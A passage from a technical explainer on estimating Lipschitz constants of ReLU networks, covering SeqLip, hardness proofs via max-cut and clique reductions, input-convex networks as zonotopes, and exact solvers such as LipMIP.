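The proof is short. The inner product is the sum of σ_i·u_i·v_i. To make it as large as possible, we set σ_i = 1 wherever u_i·v_i is positive and σ_i = 0 elsewhere. (Keeping only the negative terms works equally well, because random vectors favour neither sign.) We can generate u and v by drawing vectors U and V of independent standard normal numbers and dividing each by its length. For large n each length is close to √n, so the sum is close to the average of the positive parts of U_i·V_i. The product is positive half the time, and the average size of a standard normal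 number is √(2/π). The sum therefore approaches

½ · √(2/π) · √(2/π) = 1/π.

The free slopes make the alignment much better. If all slopes were 1, the positive and negative terms would nearly cancel, and the inner product of two random vectors would be only on the order of 1/√n. The worst pattern sets the slope to 0 at coordinates where the vectors have opposite signs, which raises the inner product to 0.32 at any width.

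SeqLip is thus about π^(K−1) times smaller than the product bound for a network with K affine layers, independent random singular vectors and negligible second singular values. For five layers, that is π⁴, or about 97. Scaman and Virmaux describe this setting as the best improvement one can hope for. It is a useful benchmark for random vectors, but particular networks can do better, such as the two-input network, which gains a factor of 10 from a single activation layer.

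Virmaux and Scaman checked the estimate on artificial networks with 100 neurons per layer. Each weight matrix had random singular vectors, a first singular value of 1 and all others equal to r, so the product bound was always 1. SeqLip fell as they added layers, and for small r it closely followed 1/π^(K−1).

The estimate deteriorates quickly as r grows. If every alignment is 1/π and neighbouring layers have the same ratio r, Theorem 3 guarantees a factor of 0.54 per activation layer for r = 0.1 and 0.85 for r = 0.3. Above r ≈ 0.41 it guarantees no improvement. In the extreme case, where all the singular values of each layer are equal, each layer stretches every direction equally and SeqLip equals the product bound. Luo and colleagues note that the singular vectors of real layers are not independent, so the other assumption also fails in practice. Their review gives the π^(K−1) estimate as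 a formula for the true constant, but the 2018 argument supports it only for SeqLip, and the true constant may be far lower.

### What the smaller maxima cost

As with the formal constant, each maximum occurs with every slope at 0 or 1, so a computer can find it by trying every pattern of slopes in one layer and computing the spectral norm of a small matrix for each. Scaman and Virmaux do this for layers of up to about 20 neurons. A 20-neuron layer has 2²⁰ patterns, or about a million.

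SeqLip searches far fewer patterns than computing the formal constant requires. A network with four affine layers and 20 neurons in each of its three hidden layers has 2⁶⁰ free patterns, about 10¹⁸, but SeqLip needs only three searches of about a million patterns each. With ten affine layers of the same width, the formal constant involves about 10⁵⁴ patterns and SeqLip fewer than 10 million. The number of patterns SeqLip searches grows only in proportion to depth, but the search for a layer doubles with every neuron added to it, and a single layer of 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ patterns.

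A better search algorithm is unlikely to remove this obstacle. For two affine layers, SeqLip equals the formal constant, and if the rows of M_1 are linearly independent, it also equals the true constant. Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing the true constant of such networks is NP-hard, so computing SeqLip exactly is NP-hard too, even though the split confines the problem to one layer at a time.

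For wider layers they use a heuristic called Greedy SeqLip, which looks for each maximum by gradient ascent. Write one factor as A·diag(σ)·B, and suppose it stretches the input direction q most and sends it to the output direction p. The derivative of the norm with respect to the slope σ_j is then

(p · column j of A) × (row j of B · q).

A positive value means that raising σ_j increases the norm. The search moves all the slopes in the directions that increase it, keeps them between 0 and 1, recomputes p and q by the power method, and repeats until the norm stops increasing.

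Such a search can stop at the wrong pattern. For example, if M_1 = (1, 1)ᵀ and M_2 = (3, −1), then f(x) = 3·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), and the true constant is 2. The Jacobian with free slopes is 3σ_1 − σ_2, whose largest absolute value is 3, so SeqLip is 3. If the search starts at σ_1 = 0.1 and σ_2 = 0.9, the Jacobian is −0.6. The quickest way to increase its absolute value is to make it more negative, so the search lowers σ_1 to 0, raises σ_2 to 1 and stops at an absolute value of 1. This is below both SeqLip and the true constant. One in six random starting points leads to this result. Running the search from many starting points and keeping the largest value makes failure less likely but does not rule it out.

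Wide layers are a second difficulty because SeqLip needs the singular vectors of every matrix as well as its norm. A reviewer of Scaman and Virmaux's paper warned that full singular value decompositions can require a lot of computation. For their largest networks, Scaman and Virmaux keep only the 200 largest singular values of each layer. This removes rows and columns from the matrix in each factor, which can lower the matrix's norm but never raise it.

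Truncation alone can also make the result smaller than the true constant. In the version of the small network with M_3 = (1, 1), the true constant and SeqLip are both 5. If we keep only the larger singular value of M_2, the two factors each have length 2, so the computed bound is 4. The four-block inequality from the proof of Theorem 3 would allow a correction for the discarded singular values, but it would make the bound larger. There is no such simple correction for a search that stopped too early.

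A value from Greedy SeqLip, with or without truncation, is therefore at most SeqLip and may lie on either side of the true constant, so a certified radius computed from it carries no guarantee. This explains why descriptions of the method conflict. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes SeqLip as a certified global bound, which is correct when each maximum is exact. But Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan (2021), in *LipBaB*, list it as heuristic because of its greedy search, and so do Jordan and Dimakis, who compared it with exact values.

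It is less clear how often the search fails in practice. Scaman and Virmaux found that it came within 1% of the exact maximum wherever they could compute one, and the error was below 0.01% in their tests with 20 neurons per layer. But the heuristic isn't needed where the maximum can be computed exactly, and these results are little evidence of how accurate it is for layers with hundreds or thousands of neurons.

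A later test, in *Towards an Evaluation of Lipschitz Constant Estimation Algorithms* (Piat, Fadili and colleagues, 2022), was less favourable. It used ReLU networks built to have a true constant of exactly 1. Each layer's most-stretched output direction has no negative entries, so the ReLUs pass it on unchanged, and it is also the direction that the next layer stretches most. The product bound is therefore also 1, and so is SeqLip, which lies between the true constant and the product bound. Setting every slope to 1 attains each maximum, so the correct pattern is easy to describe.

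Piat and colleagues expected greedy algorithms to do exceptionally well on such networks, but they report that SeqLip rarely gives the correct value when the solver is unsuitable, and they call the greedy result a "false" upper bound. No pattern gives more than 1 here, so any error in the search must be an underestimate. A genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate patterns and recombines the best ones, came close to 1 on the smaller networks, so the greedy solver caused the error, not the SeqLip formula. The comparison gives no failure rate for trained networks, because these networks are unusual by design and the results are single runs without averages. It does show that the close agreement found in 2018 does not hold for every network and implementation.

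### The measurements of 2018

The most informative tests used networks with only two inputs, for which a fine grid of points approximates the true constant well. Scaman and Virmaux generated 15,000 points from a random smooth function and trained ReLU networks with 20 neurons per layer to fit them. At this width they could compute SeqLip exactly.

| Affine layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Grid search | Product bound ÷ SeqLip | SeqLip ÷ grid search |
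|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 | 1.8 | 10 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 | 2.3 | 20 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 7.8 | 144 |

SeqLip improves on the product bound at every depth, by a factor that grows with depth from 1.5 to 7.8. The ratio of SeqLip to the grid value grows much faster, from 3.3 to 144. Both ratios grow because the errors from each layer multiply. On average, the product bound is too large by a factor of 1.7 to 2.2 per activation layer. SeqLip removes an average factor of 1.15 to 1.26 per layer, far less than the π of the random setting, and the remaining error still compounds with depth.

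Even so, SeqLip is much better than the alternative that takes the least compute in the same test, the product of the Frobenius norms (each the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries). That product needs no singular values, but it came to 648 for four layers and 7.3 million for ten.

The table doesn't separate the remaining error due to the split from that due to the free patterns. The error from the free patterns may be large here. In the first hidden layer, each of the 20 neurons switches on or off along a straight line in the plane of inputs, and 20 lines divide a plane into at most 211 regions. SeqLip searches about a million patterns for that layer, so nearly all of them are impossible. Separating the two errors would require computing the formal constant, which even for the four-layer network is a maximum over 10¹⁸ patterns.

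For convolutional networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Scaman and Virmaux used the greedy search with 200 singular values per layer. A grid is impossible with hundreds of inputs, so they compared the result with the largest Jacobian norm found by simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse point to escape a local maximum.

| Affine layers | Product bound | Greedy SeqLip | Largest norm found | Product bound ÷ Greedy SeqLip |
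|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 174 | 86 | 25.5 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 790 | 335 | 22.2 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 12,141 | 3,629 | 43.6 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 4.5 million | 820,000 | 108 | 5.4 |

Here too, the greedy value remains far above the largest norm that the search found. For ten layers it is still about 7,600 times that norm, despite a 5.4-fold gain. The true gap is probably smaller, because annealing tends to miss the maximum. On the ten-layer network with two inputs, annealing found only 5.8, while the grid found 17.1. If the greedy value were a guaranteed bound, it would raise the certified radius for a margin of 2 from 0.0000003 to 0.0000017.

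AlexNet was the largest network in the study. The greedy search, again with 200 singular values per layer, gave 5.45 million, which is between six and seven times smaller than the product bound of 36 million. Scaman and Virmaux call the 5.45 million figure an approximation of an upper bound and leave open whether the true constant is close to it or far below. One reviewer of their paper considered the improvement of about one order of magnitude small, because the product bound is probably too pessimistic by much more. Semidefinite programming has since produced much tighter bounds than the product bound, though *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes such methods as still much less scalable.

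The AlexNet values may also be too low for a reason unrelated to SeqLip. AlexNet contains max-pooling layers, which output the largest number in each small window of their input, and Scaman and Virmaux list the constant of max-pooling as 1. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (Avant and Morgansen, 2021) shows that this is right only if the windows do not overlap. AlexNet's windows are three pixels wide and move two pixels at a time, so one input can be the largest number in four windows and change four outputs. The constant of such a layer is √4 = 2. AlexNet has three of these layers, so a calculation that counts each as 1 could be too low by a factor of up to 2³ = 8.

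Avant and Morgansen also ran the SeqLip estimate. They obtained 72,000 for a seven-layer network trained on MNIST, 7,000 for an eight-layer network trained on small colour photographs, and 174 million for AlexNet. The AlexNet estimate is 32 times the one reported in 2018 and exceeds the product bound reported then. They do not explain the difference, which the pooling layers alone could not account for. For VGG-16, a deeper image classifier with 16 affine layers, they stopped the calculation after 48 hours without a result. Their own method, which works layer by layer to bound the local constant around one image, took 52 minutes on the same network.

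## Why can no fast algorithm give the exact value, or even a good approximation?

The exact constant is a maximum over activation patterns, and the searches described so far either try an enormous number of patterns or may miss the largest norm. Results from complexity theory make it very unlikely that a better search method could avoid both problems. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for networks with two affine layers. For networks with three or more, approximating the constant within any fixed factor is also NP-hard.

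### What "hard" means here

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as the square or the cube. For a neural network, the size is the number of bits needed to write down its weights and biases. Many important problems have no known polynomial-time algorithm. One of them is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all hold at once. Each condition involves three true-or-false variables, as in "a or b or not c".

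A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also give one for 3-SAT and for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. The usual way to prove this is a reduction, a procedure that turns every instance of a known hard problem into an instance of the new one. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithms (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the stronger assumption that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables n, which rules out even a running time of 2^√n. Researchers use it to estimate how slow an algorithm has to be, not only to show that it cannot be polynomial.

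All the hardness results below rest on assumptions of this kind and concern the worst case. A reduction produces networks whose weights encode a hard problem and shows that no algorithm is fast on all such networks as they grow. An algorithm may still be fast on many trained networks, and these results don't give the running time for any particular network.

### Maximising a quadratic with a two-layer network

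Scaman and Virmaux start from an NP-hard problem about a convex quadratic function. Given vectors h_1, …, h_m, the task is to choose numbers σ_1, …, σ_n between 0 and 1 that make

(h_1·σ)² + (h_2·σ)² + … + (h_m·σ)²

as large as possible. As with the formal constant, some best choice has every σ_j equal to 0 or 1, but there are 2ⁿ such choices.

The maximum-cut problem is a special case that shows where the difficulty comes from. A graph is a set of nodes, with edges joining some pairs. We want to divide the nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. We set σ_j = 1 for the nodes in one group and σ_j = 0 for the rest. For an edge between nodes i and j, (σ_i − σ_j)² is then 1 if the edge crosses between the groups and 0 otherwise. Adding these squares over all edges counts the crossing edges, and the sum has the form above. Moving one node to the other group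 changes how many crossing edges we gain or lose by moving its neighbours, so we cannot settle the nodes one at a time.

The network for the general problem has one input for each vector h_i and one hidden neuron for each σ_j. The vectors h_i are the columns of M_1, and M_2 is a single row of ones. With free slopes σ, the Jacobian is

M_2 diag(σ) M_1 = (h_1·σ, h_2·σ, …, h_m·σ).

The spectral norm of a matrix with one row is the Euclidean length of that row, so its square is the quadratic we want to maximise. The maximum of the quadratic is therefore the square of the network's formal constant. (In their proof, Scaman and Virmaux call the sum of squares the spectral norm, but their next formula has the square in the right place, and the slip does not affect the result.)

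For a triangle, a graph with three nodes and all three possible edges, this recipe gives

f(x) = ReLU(x_1 + x_3) + ReLU(x_2 − x_1) + ReLU(−x_2 − x_3).

Where only the first neuron is on, the Jacobian is (1, 0, 1), which has norm √2. This corresponds to separating the first node of the triangle from the other two, which cuts two edges. No division of the nodes cuts all three edges, so no activation pattern gives a norm above √2.

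As we saw, if the rows of M_1 are linearly independent, every pattern is realisable and the formal constant equals the true one. Scaman and Virmaux ensure this independence by requiring the matrix of the quadratic to have full rank. The triangle network fails this condition because its three neurons' inputs always add up to zero, so they can never all be positive. We can fix this by giving each neuron an extra input of its own with a weight of 0.1. Each neuron that is on then adds 0.01 to the squared norm. The best pattern has two neurons on, so L² = 2.02, and rounding down gives the size of the largest cut. For a graph with more nodes, we choose a smaller extra weight so that these additions total less than 1.

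A fast exact algorithm for the Lipschitz constant would also solve the maximum-cut problem quickly for every graph, because the network that encodes a graph takes very little time to build. This network has only two affine layers and one output, with no biases and all output weights equal to 1.

This argument works only if L is computed to high precision. If the largest cut has 1,000,000 edges, L is about 1,000, and with one more edge it would be about 1,000.0005. An estimate that is off by 1% could not distinguish the two, so the reduction does not rule out a fast algorithm for approximating L.

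### Why approximation is hard too

An approximation algorithm with ratio r guarantees an answer within a factor of r of the true constant. Jordan and Dimakis proved that for some norms, even a very large ratio is hard to guarantee. They relate the Lipschitz constant to the maximum independent set of a graph, which is the largest set of nodes with no two sharing an edge. In a graph with d nodes, any single node is an independent set, and its size is within a factor of d of the maximum. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio much better than this trivial one, not even d^0.99.

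Jordan and Dimakis prove the same limit for ReLU networks with one output, where d is now the size of the network's description, which grows at least in proportion to the numbers of inputs and neurons. The theorem applies when the length of an input change is the sum of the absolute values of its entries (the ℓ1 norm) or the largest of those values (the ℓ∞ norm), but it does not cover the Euclidean norm. For d = 10,000, a ratio of d^0.9 is about 4,000, although the theorem concerns growth with d and not any single size.

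Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger result in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. For networks with three or more affine layers, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any approximation ratio for the Lipschitz constant unless P = NP. This holds for every ℓp norm, including ℓ1, ℓ2 (the Euclidean norm) and ℓ∞.

The short proof relies on the hardness of a simpler question. Given a two-layer network g with one output, is g(x) positive for some input x? Froese, Grillo and Skutella proved in 2025 that this question is NP-hard. If we pass the output through one more ReLU, we get the three-layer network ReLU(g(x)). If g is never positive, this network outputs zero everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is 0. If g is positive somewhere, the constant is greater than 0. An approximation within any finite factor would have to be 0 in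 the first case and positive in the second, so computing it would also answer the NP-hard question.

The result still holds if we exclude networks whose constant is exactly zero, which no useful network has. If we multiply ReLU(g(x)) by a large factor and add a new input t to the output, the constant is 1 when g is never positive and otherwise as large as we like, say above a million. An algorithm that could tell these two cases apart would still answer the hard question of whether g is ever positive.

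This argument depends on the third layer. A polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a two-layer network outputs zero everywhere, so the same argument would not prove hardness for two-layer networks.

### Does it help to have few inputs?

The networks in these reductions can have many inputs, but some real networks have only a few. Researchers also often assume that high-dimensional data such as images lie close to a surface of much lower dimension. It is therefore worth asking whether the problem becomes easy when the number of inputs d is small.

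For a fixed number of inputs and layers, it does become polynomial. Froese and colleagues analyse a direct method that lists every region on which the network is affine. Each neuron in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a hyperplane, which is a line if there are two inputs. With n neurons, these hyperplanes cut the input space into at most

1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from n. This number grows like n^d. Inside any one region the first hidden layer is affine, so each neuron of the second hidden layer also switches along a hyperplane there. Those hyperplanes cut the region into at most as many pieces again. For each piece, the algorithm stores the linear inequalities that define it and the affine map that the network computes on it, and it discards combinations of inequalities that leave no volume. After the last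 hidden layer, it takes the largest Jacobian norm on the list.

A network with ℓ affine layers has ℓ − 1 hidden layers, so it has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) regions. The limits for three affine layers and 100 neurons per hidden layer are as follows.

| Inputs | Regions after one hidden layer | Regions after two hidden layers | n^((ℓ−1)d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,051 | 26 million | 10⁸ |
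| 10 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 10⁴⁰ |

Both counts are far below the 2²⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁶⁰ conceivable on-off patterns of the 200 neurons. A computer that processed a million regions per second would need up to 26 seconds for two inputs, but still up to 12 trillion years for ten.

A running time of n^d grows quickly with d because d is in the exponent of n. With n = 100 neurons and d = 10 inputs, it comes to 10²⁰ steps, whereas 2^d · n² would be about 10 million. A problem is called fixed-parameter tractable in d if some algorithm solves it in time g(d) times a polynomial in the input size. The function g may grow very fast, but the power of the input size must not depend on d.

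For two-layer networks, Froese and colleagues prove that the problem is W[1]-hard in d, which makes a fixed-parameter algorithm very unlikely. Researchers believe that some problems in the class W[1] have no such algorithm, and a problem is W[1]-hard if a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would give one for every problem in the class. The best-known member is the clique problem, which asks whether a graph contains k nodes all joined to one another. Checking every group of k nodes takes about n^k steps, and under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, any algorithm for the problem needs an exponent that grows in proportion to k.

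### Turning a clique into a slope

The reduction uses a version of the clique problem in which every node has one of k colours and the clique must contain one node of each colour. This version is just as hard. The network has one input for each colour, and each input's value selects a node.

Every node gets a whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum. If the red nodes are 1 and 2 and the green nodes are 4 and 8, the sums are 5, 9, 6 and 10, so a sum of 9 can only mean red node 1 and green node 8. The network adds up functions of two kinds:

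- For each colour, a function of that colour's input has a narrow spike of height 1 at the number of each node.
- For each pair of colours, a function has a ridge of height 1 wherever the two inputs add up to the sum belonging to an edge.

Three neurons are enough for each spike or ridge, so one hidden layer can compute all of them. The sum of all T = k + k(k − 1)/2 functions reaches T exactly when the inputs select k nodes that are all joined to one another. If the graph has no such clique, then at every input at least one function is zero, so the sum is never above T − 1.

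This construction turns the clique problem into a question about the largest output. To make it a question about slopes, Froese and colleagues add an input y and replace each x_c with x_c + T·y, so that changing y shifts all the other inputs together. Wherever a function is rising or falling, its slope with respect to y is 8T or −8T. If the graph has a clique, all T functions rise at once somewhere, so the Lipschitz constant is at least 8T². If it has no clique, at most T − 1 functions are above zero at any point, and the constant is at most 8T² − 8. For three colours, T is 6, so the constant is at least 288 with a clique and at most 280 without one.

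The network has only k + 1 inputs, so a fixed-parameter algorithm for the Lipschitz constant would give one for the clique problem. The reduction also shows that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the exponent in the running time of any algorithm for networks of fixed depth must grow at least in proportion to d. Listing the regions is therefore close to the best possible in the worst case. The gap between 288 and 280 is only about 3%, and it shrinks as k grows, so for two layers the reduction rules out an exact fixed-parameter algorithm but not an approximate one. With three layers, the extra ReLU from the previous argument makes approximation within any ratio W[1]-hard in d as well.

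Depth can make the problem hard even for a network with a single input. Froese and colleagues build networks in which that input is a number whose digits encode k separate choices. The early layers extract the digits, and the later layers check whether the choices are compatible. If the number of layers is unlimited, approximating the Lipschitz constant of such a network within any factor is NP-hard.

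### Convex networks and zonotopes

The hardness results leave open whether the Lipschitz constant is easier to compute for some networks with restricted weights. One example is the input-convex network, in which all weights after the first layer are zero or positive, so the output is a convex function of the input. Engineers use such networks in optimal control, for example, because a convex function is easy to minimise.

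With two affine layers and one output, we can move each positive output weight into the first layer and write the network as

f(x) = ReLU(w_1·x) + ReLU(w_2·x) + … + ReLU(w_n·x).

The formula has no biases because they do not affect the constant of an input-convex network. On each region, the gradient of f is the sum of the vectors w_i of the neurons that are on.

*Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Das, Froese and colleagues, 2026) illustrates these sums geometrically with the vectors (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Sliding the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0) up by one unit sweeps out a square. Sliding the square by (1, 1) sweeps out a hexagon with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1), (2, 2), (1, 2) and (0, 1). A shape made this way is called a zonotope. The three neurons divide the plane of inputs into six regions, and the gradients on those regions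 are the six corners of the hexagon. The corner farthest from the origin is (2, 2), so the Lipschitz constant is √8 ≈ 2.83.

Some on-off patterns are still impossible. For example, the first two neurons cannot be on while the third is off. That pattern would give the vector (1, 1), which lies inside the hexagon and does not affect the maximum. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, give a short proof that impossible patterns never matter for these networks. ReLU(w·x) is the largest value of λ(w·x) for λ between 0 and 1. Summing over the neurons, f(x) is the largest value of z·x over all points z in the zonotope. Let z be the point farthest from the origin, at distance R, and let u be the unit vector pointing towards it. Then f(u) is at least z·u = R, while f(0) = 0, so the network stretches a distance of 1 to at least R. It cannot stretch any distance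 by a factor of more than R, because no point of the zonotope is farther from the origin. The formal and true constants are therefore equal.

Finding the farthest corner remains NP-hard when the number of inputs is large. The network in Scaman and Virmaux's reduction has only positive output weights, so it is already input-convex. The remaining question is what happens when d is small, and the answer depends on how we measure the size of an input change:

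- With the ℓ1 norm, the constant is the largest absolute entry of any gradient. We only need to know how far the zonotope extends along each axis, so the problem takes polynomial time. The constant in the example is 2.
- With the ℓ∞ norm, the constant is the largest sum of absolute entries. There are 2^d ways to assign signs to the d entries, and for each one the problem is linear. It is therefore fixed-parameter tractable. The constant in the example is 4.
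- With the Euclidean norm or any other ℓp norm for a rational p strictly between 1 and ∞, the problem is W[1]-hard in d.

Froese and colleagues prove the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ results for input-convex networks of any depth. Without the restriction on weights, both problems are NP-hard, and W[1]-hard in d, even for two-layer networks.

The case of p between 1 and ∞ was posed as an open problem at the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), and several groups settled it independently in 2026. An automated AI pipeline produced a proof for the Euclidean norm in July, and Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana proved the same case by a different method. Cao, Qi and Wang, and separately Das and colleagues, proved the result for every rational p between 1 and ∞. Das and colleagues report that language models produced the first versions of their two reductions in May from fairly basic prompts. They describe those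 proofs as flawed and overly technical, and spent the following months correcting them and working out the geometry behind them.

All of these proofs use points on a circle (or its ℓp counterpart). Das and colleagues again start from the clique problem with k colours. For each colour, they place the nodes on a circle in a separate plane and add the point opposite each node. These points are the corners of a polygon, which is a zonotope. The corners are all equally far from the centre and every other point is closer, so when the polygons are combined into one zonotope, its farthest points correspond to choosing one node of each colour. They then add small extra vectors that push a corner slightly farther out when the chosen nodes are joined by edges, so that the corner representing a clique, if there is one, is the farthest of all. The construction uses only 2k inputs, so here too the exponent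 must grow in proportion to d under the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana use a different graph problem and need 11k + 1 inputs, which gives a slightly weaker limit on the exponent. However, their hard networks are very simple, since each first-layer neuron has at most nine nonzero weights, all integers.

### Approximating the constant of a convex network

We can approximate the Lipschitz constant of a two-layer convex network well when the network has few inputs. Without biases, the Euclidean constant is the largest value of f on the unit sphere, as the proof above shows, so we can evaluate f at many points on the sphere and keep the largest value. If one of these points is at an angle θ from the point where f is largest, the value we keep is at least cos θ times the true constant.

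If a network has two inputs, 100 evenly spaced directions always include one within 1.8° of the best. The largest value found among them is at least 99.95% of the true constant, however many neurons the network has. Dividing that value by cos 1.8° gives the guaranteed upper bound that certification requires.

The number of directions has to grow with the number of inputs, d. For a relative error of ε, it grows roughly like (1/ε)^((d−1)/2) times a factor that depends on d. Cao, Qi and Wang give a deterministic algorithm whose running time depends on ε in nearly the same way. For any fixed error, the exponent on the network's size in the running time no longer depends on d, so the approximation is fixed-parameter tractable even though the exact problem is not.

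High accuracy still takes a lot of computation. Halving the permitted error multiplies the number of directions by about 1.4 with two inputs, but by about 23 with ten. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove that, unless all of W[1] is fixed-parameter tractable, no deterministic algorithm can avoid this kind of growth by running in time g(d) times a polynomial in the network's size and 1/ε. Cao, Qi and Wang show that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the power of 1/ε in the running time must grow in proportion to d.

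## How do exact algorithms work, and how large a network can they handle?

Despite the hardness results, an algorithm may find the exact constant of a particular small network in reasonable time. To avoid trying every activation pattern, it has to rule out large groups of patterns at once, either because no input produces them or because none of them can give the largest Jacobian norm.

Jordan and Dimakis published the first such algorithm, LipMIP, in 2020. It translates the problem into linear constraints for a general-purpose solver. Bhowmick and colleagues' LipBaB (2021) instead divides the input space into pieces. Splittgerber's *ExLipBaB* (2026) extends LipBaB to activation functions other than ReLU. Splittgerber knew of no other exact method for networks that were not specially constructed.

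A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to show how both methods work:

f(x) = 4·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1), for x between −2 and 2.

The network's slope is 0 below x = −1, −1 between −1 and 0, and 3 above 0, so L = 3. If the two neurons have slopes a_1 and a_2, the Jacobian is 4a_1 − a_2. The formal constant is 4, reached when the first neuron is on and the second is off. No input produces that pattern, because x + 1 is positive whenever x is.

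### LipMIP: a network written as inequalities

A linear program maximises a linear function of several variables subject to linear inequalities. Solvers can handle very large linear programs. A mixed-integer program also requires some of the variables to be whole numbers. Solving one can take exponential time in the worst case, but solvers often finish much sooner.

LipMIP gives each neuron a variable a, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The program then has to express two calculations. The forward pass computes every neuron's input from x, and the backward pass computes the Jacobian, starting from the output. Jordan and Dimakis build both from three operators:

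- The affine operator computes Wx + b, which is already linear.
- The conditional operator sets a to 1 if a neuron's input z is positive and to 0 if z is negative. If z is zero, it allows either value.
- The switch operator multiplies a number t by a.

In the forward pass, ReLU(z) equals z·a, where a is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. The backward pass multiplies the derivative from the later layers by the neuron's slope, which is the same a. Using the same variable in both passes ties the slopes to the input x, a link that the formal constant omits.

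Suppose we know that z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Two inequalities then express the conditional operator:

l·(1 − a) ≤ z ≤ u·a.

If a = 1, they require z to lie between 0 and u. If a = 0, they require it to lie between l and 0. (The appendix of Jordan and Dimakis prints a different pair, which would exclude some valid inputs. This is the standard form.)

The switch operator y = t·a multiplies two variables, which a linear program does not allow. If t lies between l and u, with l ≤ 0 ≤ u, four linear inequalities have the same effect:

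l·a ≤ y ≤ u·a and t − u·(1 − a) ≤ y ≤ t − l·(1 − a).

If a = 0, the first pair forces y to be 0. If a = 1, the second pair forces y to equal t.

In the example, the first neuron's input x lies between −2 and 2, and the second neuron's input x + 1 lies between −1 and 3. The constraints are therefore

−2(1 − a_1) ≤ x ≤ 2a_1 and −(1 − a_2) ≤ x + 1 ≤ 3a_2.

Setting a_1 = 1 requires x ≥ 0, and setting a_2 = 0 requires x ≤ −1. No x satisfies both conditions, so the solver's maximum of |4a_1 − a_2| is 3, which is the true Lipschitz constant.

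The last step is to compute the norm of the gradient. For a network with one output, this is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries if input changes are measured in the ℓ∞ norm, or the largest absolute value if they are measured in the ℓ1 norm. The same operators can express both, because |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t) and max(s, t) = s + ReLU(t − s). The Euclidean norm involves squares, so LipMIP does not cover it.

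### Why each neuron needs bounds

The inequalities contain the bounds l and u, so the program needs a finite range for every number that enters a conditional or a switch. LipMIP therefore works only on a bounded region, and the Lipschitz constant it computes is local to that region.

Jordan and Dimakis find these ranges by interval propagation. If the inputs to an affine layer have midpoints c and half-widths r, its outputs have midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU then cuts off the negative part of each interval. The same method gives ranges for the derivatives in the backward pass. If a neuron's interval before ReLU lies entirely on one side of zero, its state is known and it needs no 0/1 variable.

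The ranges also affect the running time. A solver usually starts with a relaxation, in which each a may take any value between 0 and 1. This is an ordinary linear program whose maximum is at least L. In the example, the maximum is 3.67, with x = 0, a_1 = 1 and a_2 = 1/3. If the upper bound on the second neuron's input were 21 instead of 3, a_2 could fall to 1/21, and the maximum would rise to 3.95. Loose ranges thus weaken the relaxation and leave the solver more work.

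### Stopping early

After solving the relaxation, the solver picks a neuron and creates two subproblems, one with a = 0 and one with a = 1. It relaxes the remaining variables in each, solves both, and continues splitting, a strategy called branch and bound. The largest relaxed maximum among the open subproblems is an upper bound on L, and the best complete solution found so far is a lower bound. The solver can discard any subproblem whose relaxed maximum is below the lower bound, and it finishes when the two bounds meet.

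A user can therefore stop the solver at any time and keep a valid upper bound. To measure how much time this saves, Jordan and Dimakis stopped the solver once the gap between its upper and lower bounds had fallen to a given percentage. The errors in the table are relative to the exact Lipschitz constant.

| Stopping point | Random networks: time | Error | Trained networks: time | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
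| First relaxation only | 0.02 s | +462% | 0.03 s | +390% |
| Gap of 100% | 133 s | +92% | 15 s | +70% |
| Gap of 10% | 356 s | +9% | 51 s | +9% |
| Gap of 1% | 358 s | +0.7% | 60 s | +0.6% |
| Exact | 363 s | 0 | 60 s | 0 |

A bound within a factor of two took 37% of the full running time for the random networks and 24% for the trained ones. But a bound within 10% took 98% and 85%, so stopping early saves much time only if a rough bound is good enough.

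### A version for the Euclidean norm

*MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (Sbihi, Jan and Couellan, 2024) proposes a similar program that also covers the Euclidean norm. It replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass, in which a vector y of length at most 1 goes through the weight matrices and the same switches, without the biases. The output is J(x)y, and its maximum length over all such y is the spectral norm of J(x). The program contains products of variables and a squared length, so it needs a solver for mixed-integer problems with quadratic constraints.

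Sbihi and colleagues also address the ReLU's kink at zero. LipMIP assumes that the network is in general position, and may otherwise return a value above the true constant. One version of Sbihi and colleagues' program allows a neuron whose input is exactly zero to be either on or off, and gives an upper bound. The other keeps every neuron's input a small distance from zero, and gives a lower bound. If the network is in general position and the distance is small enough, both versions give the true constant.

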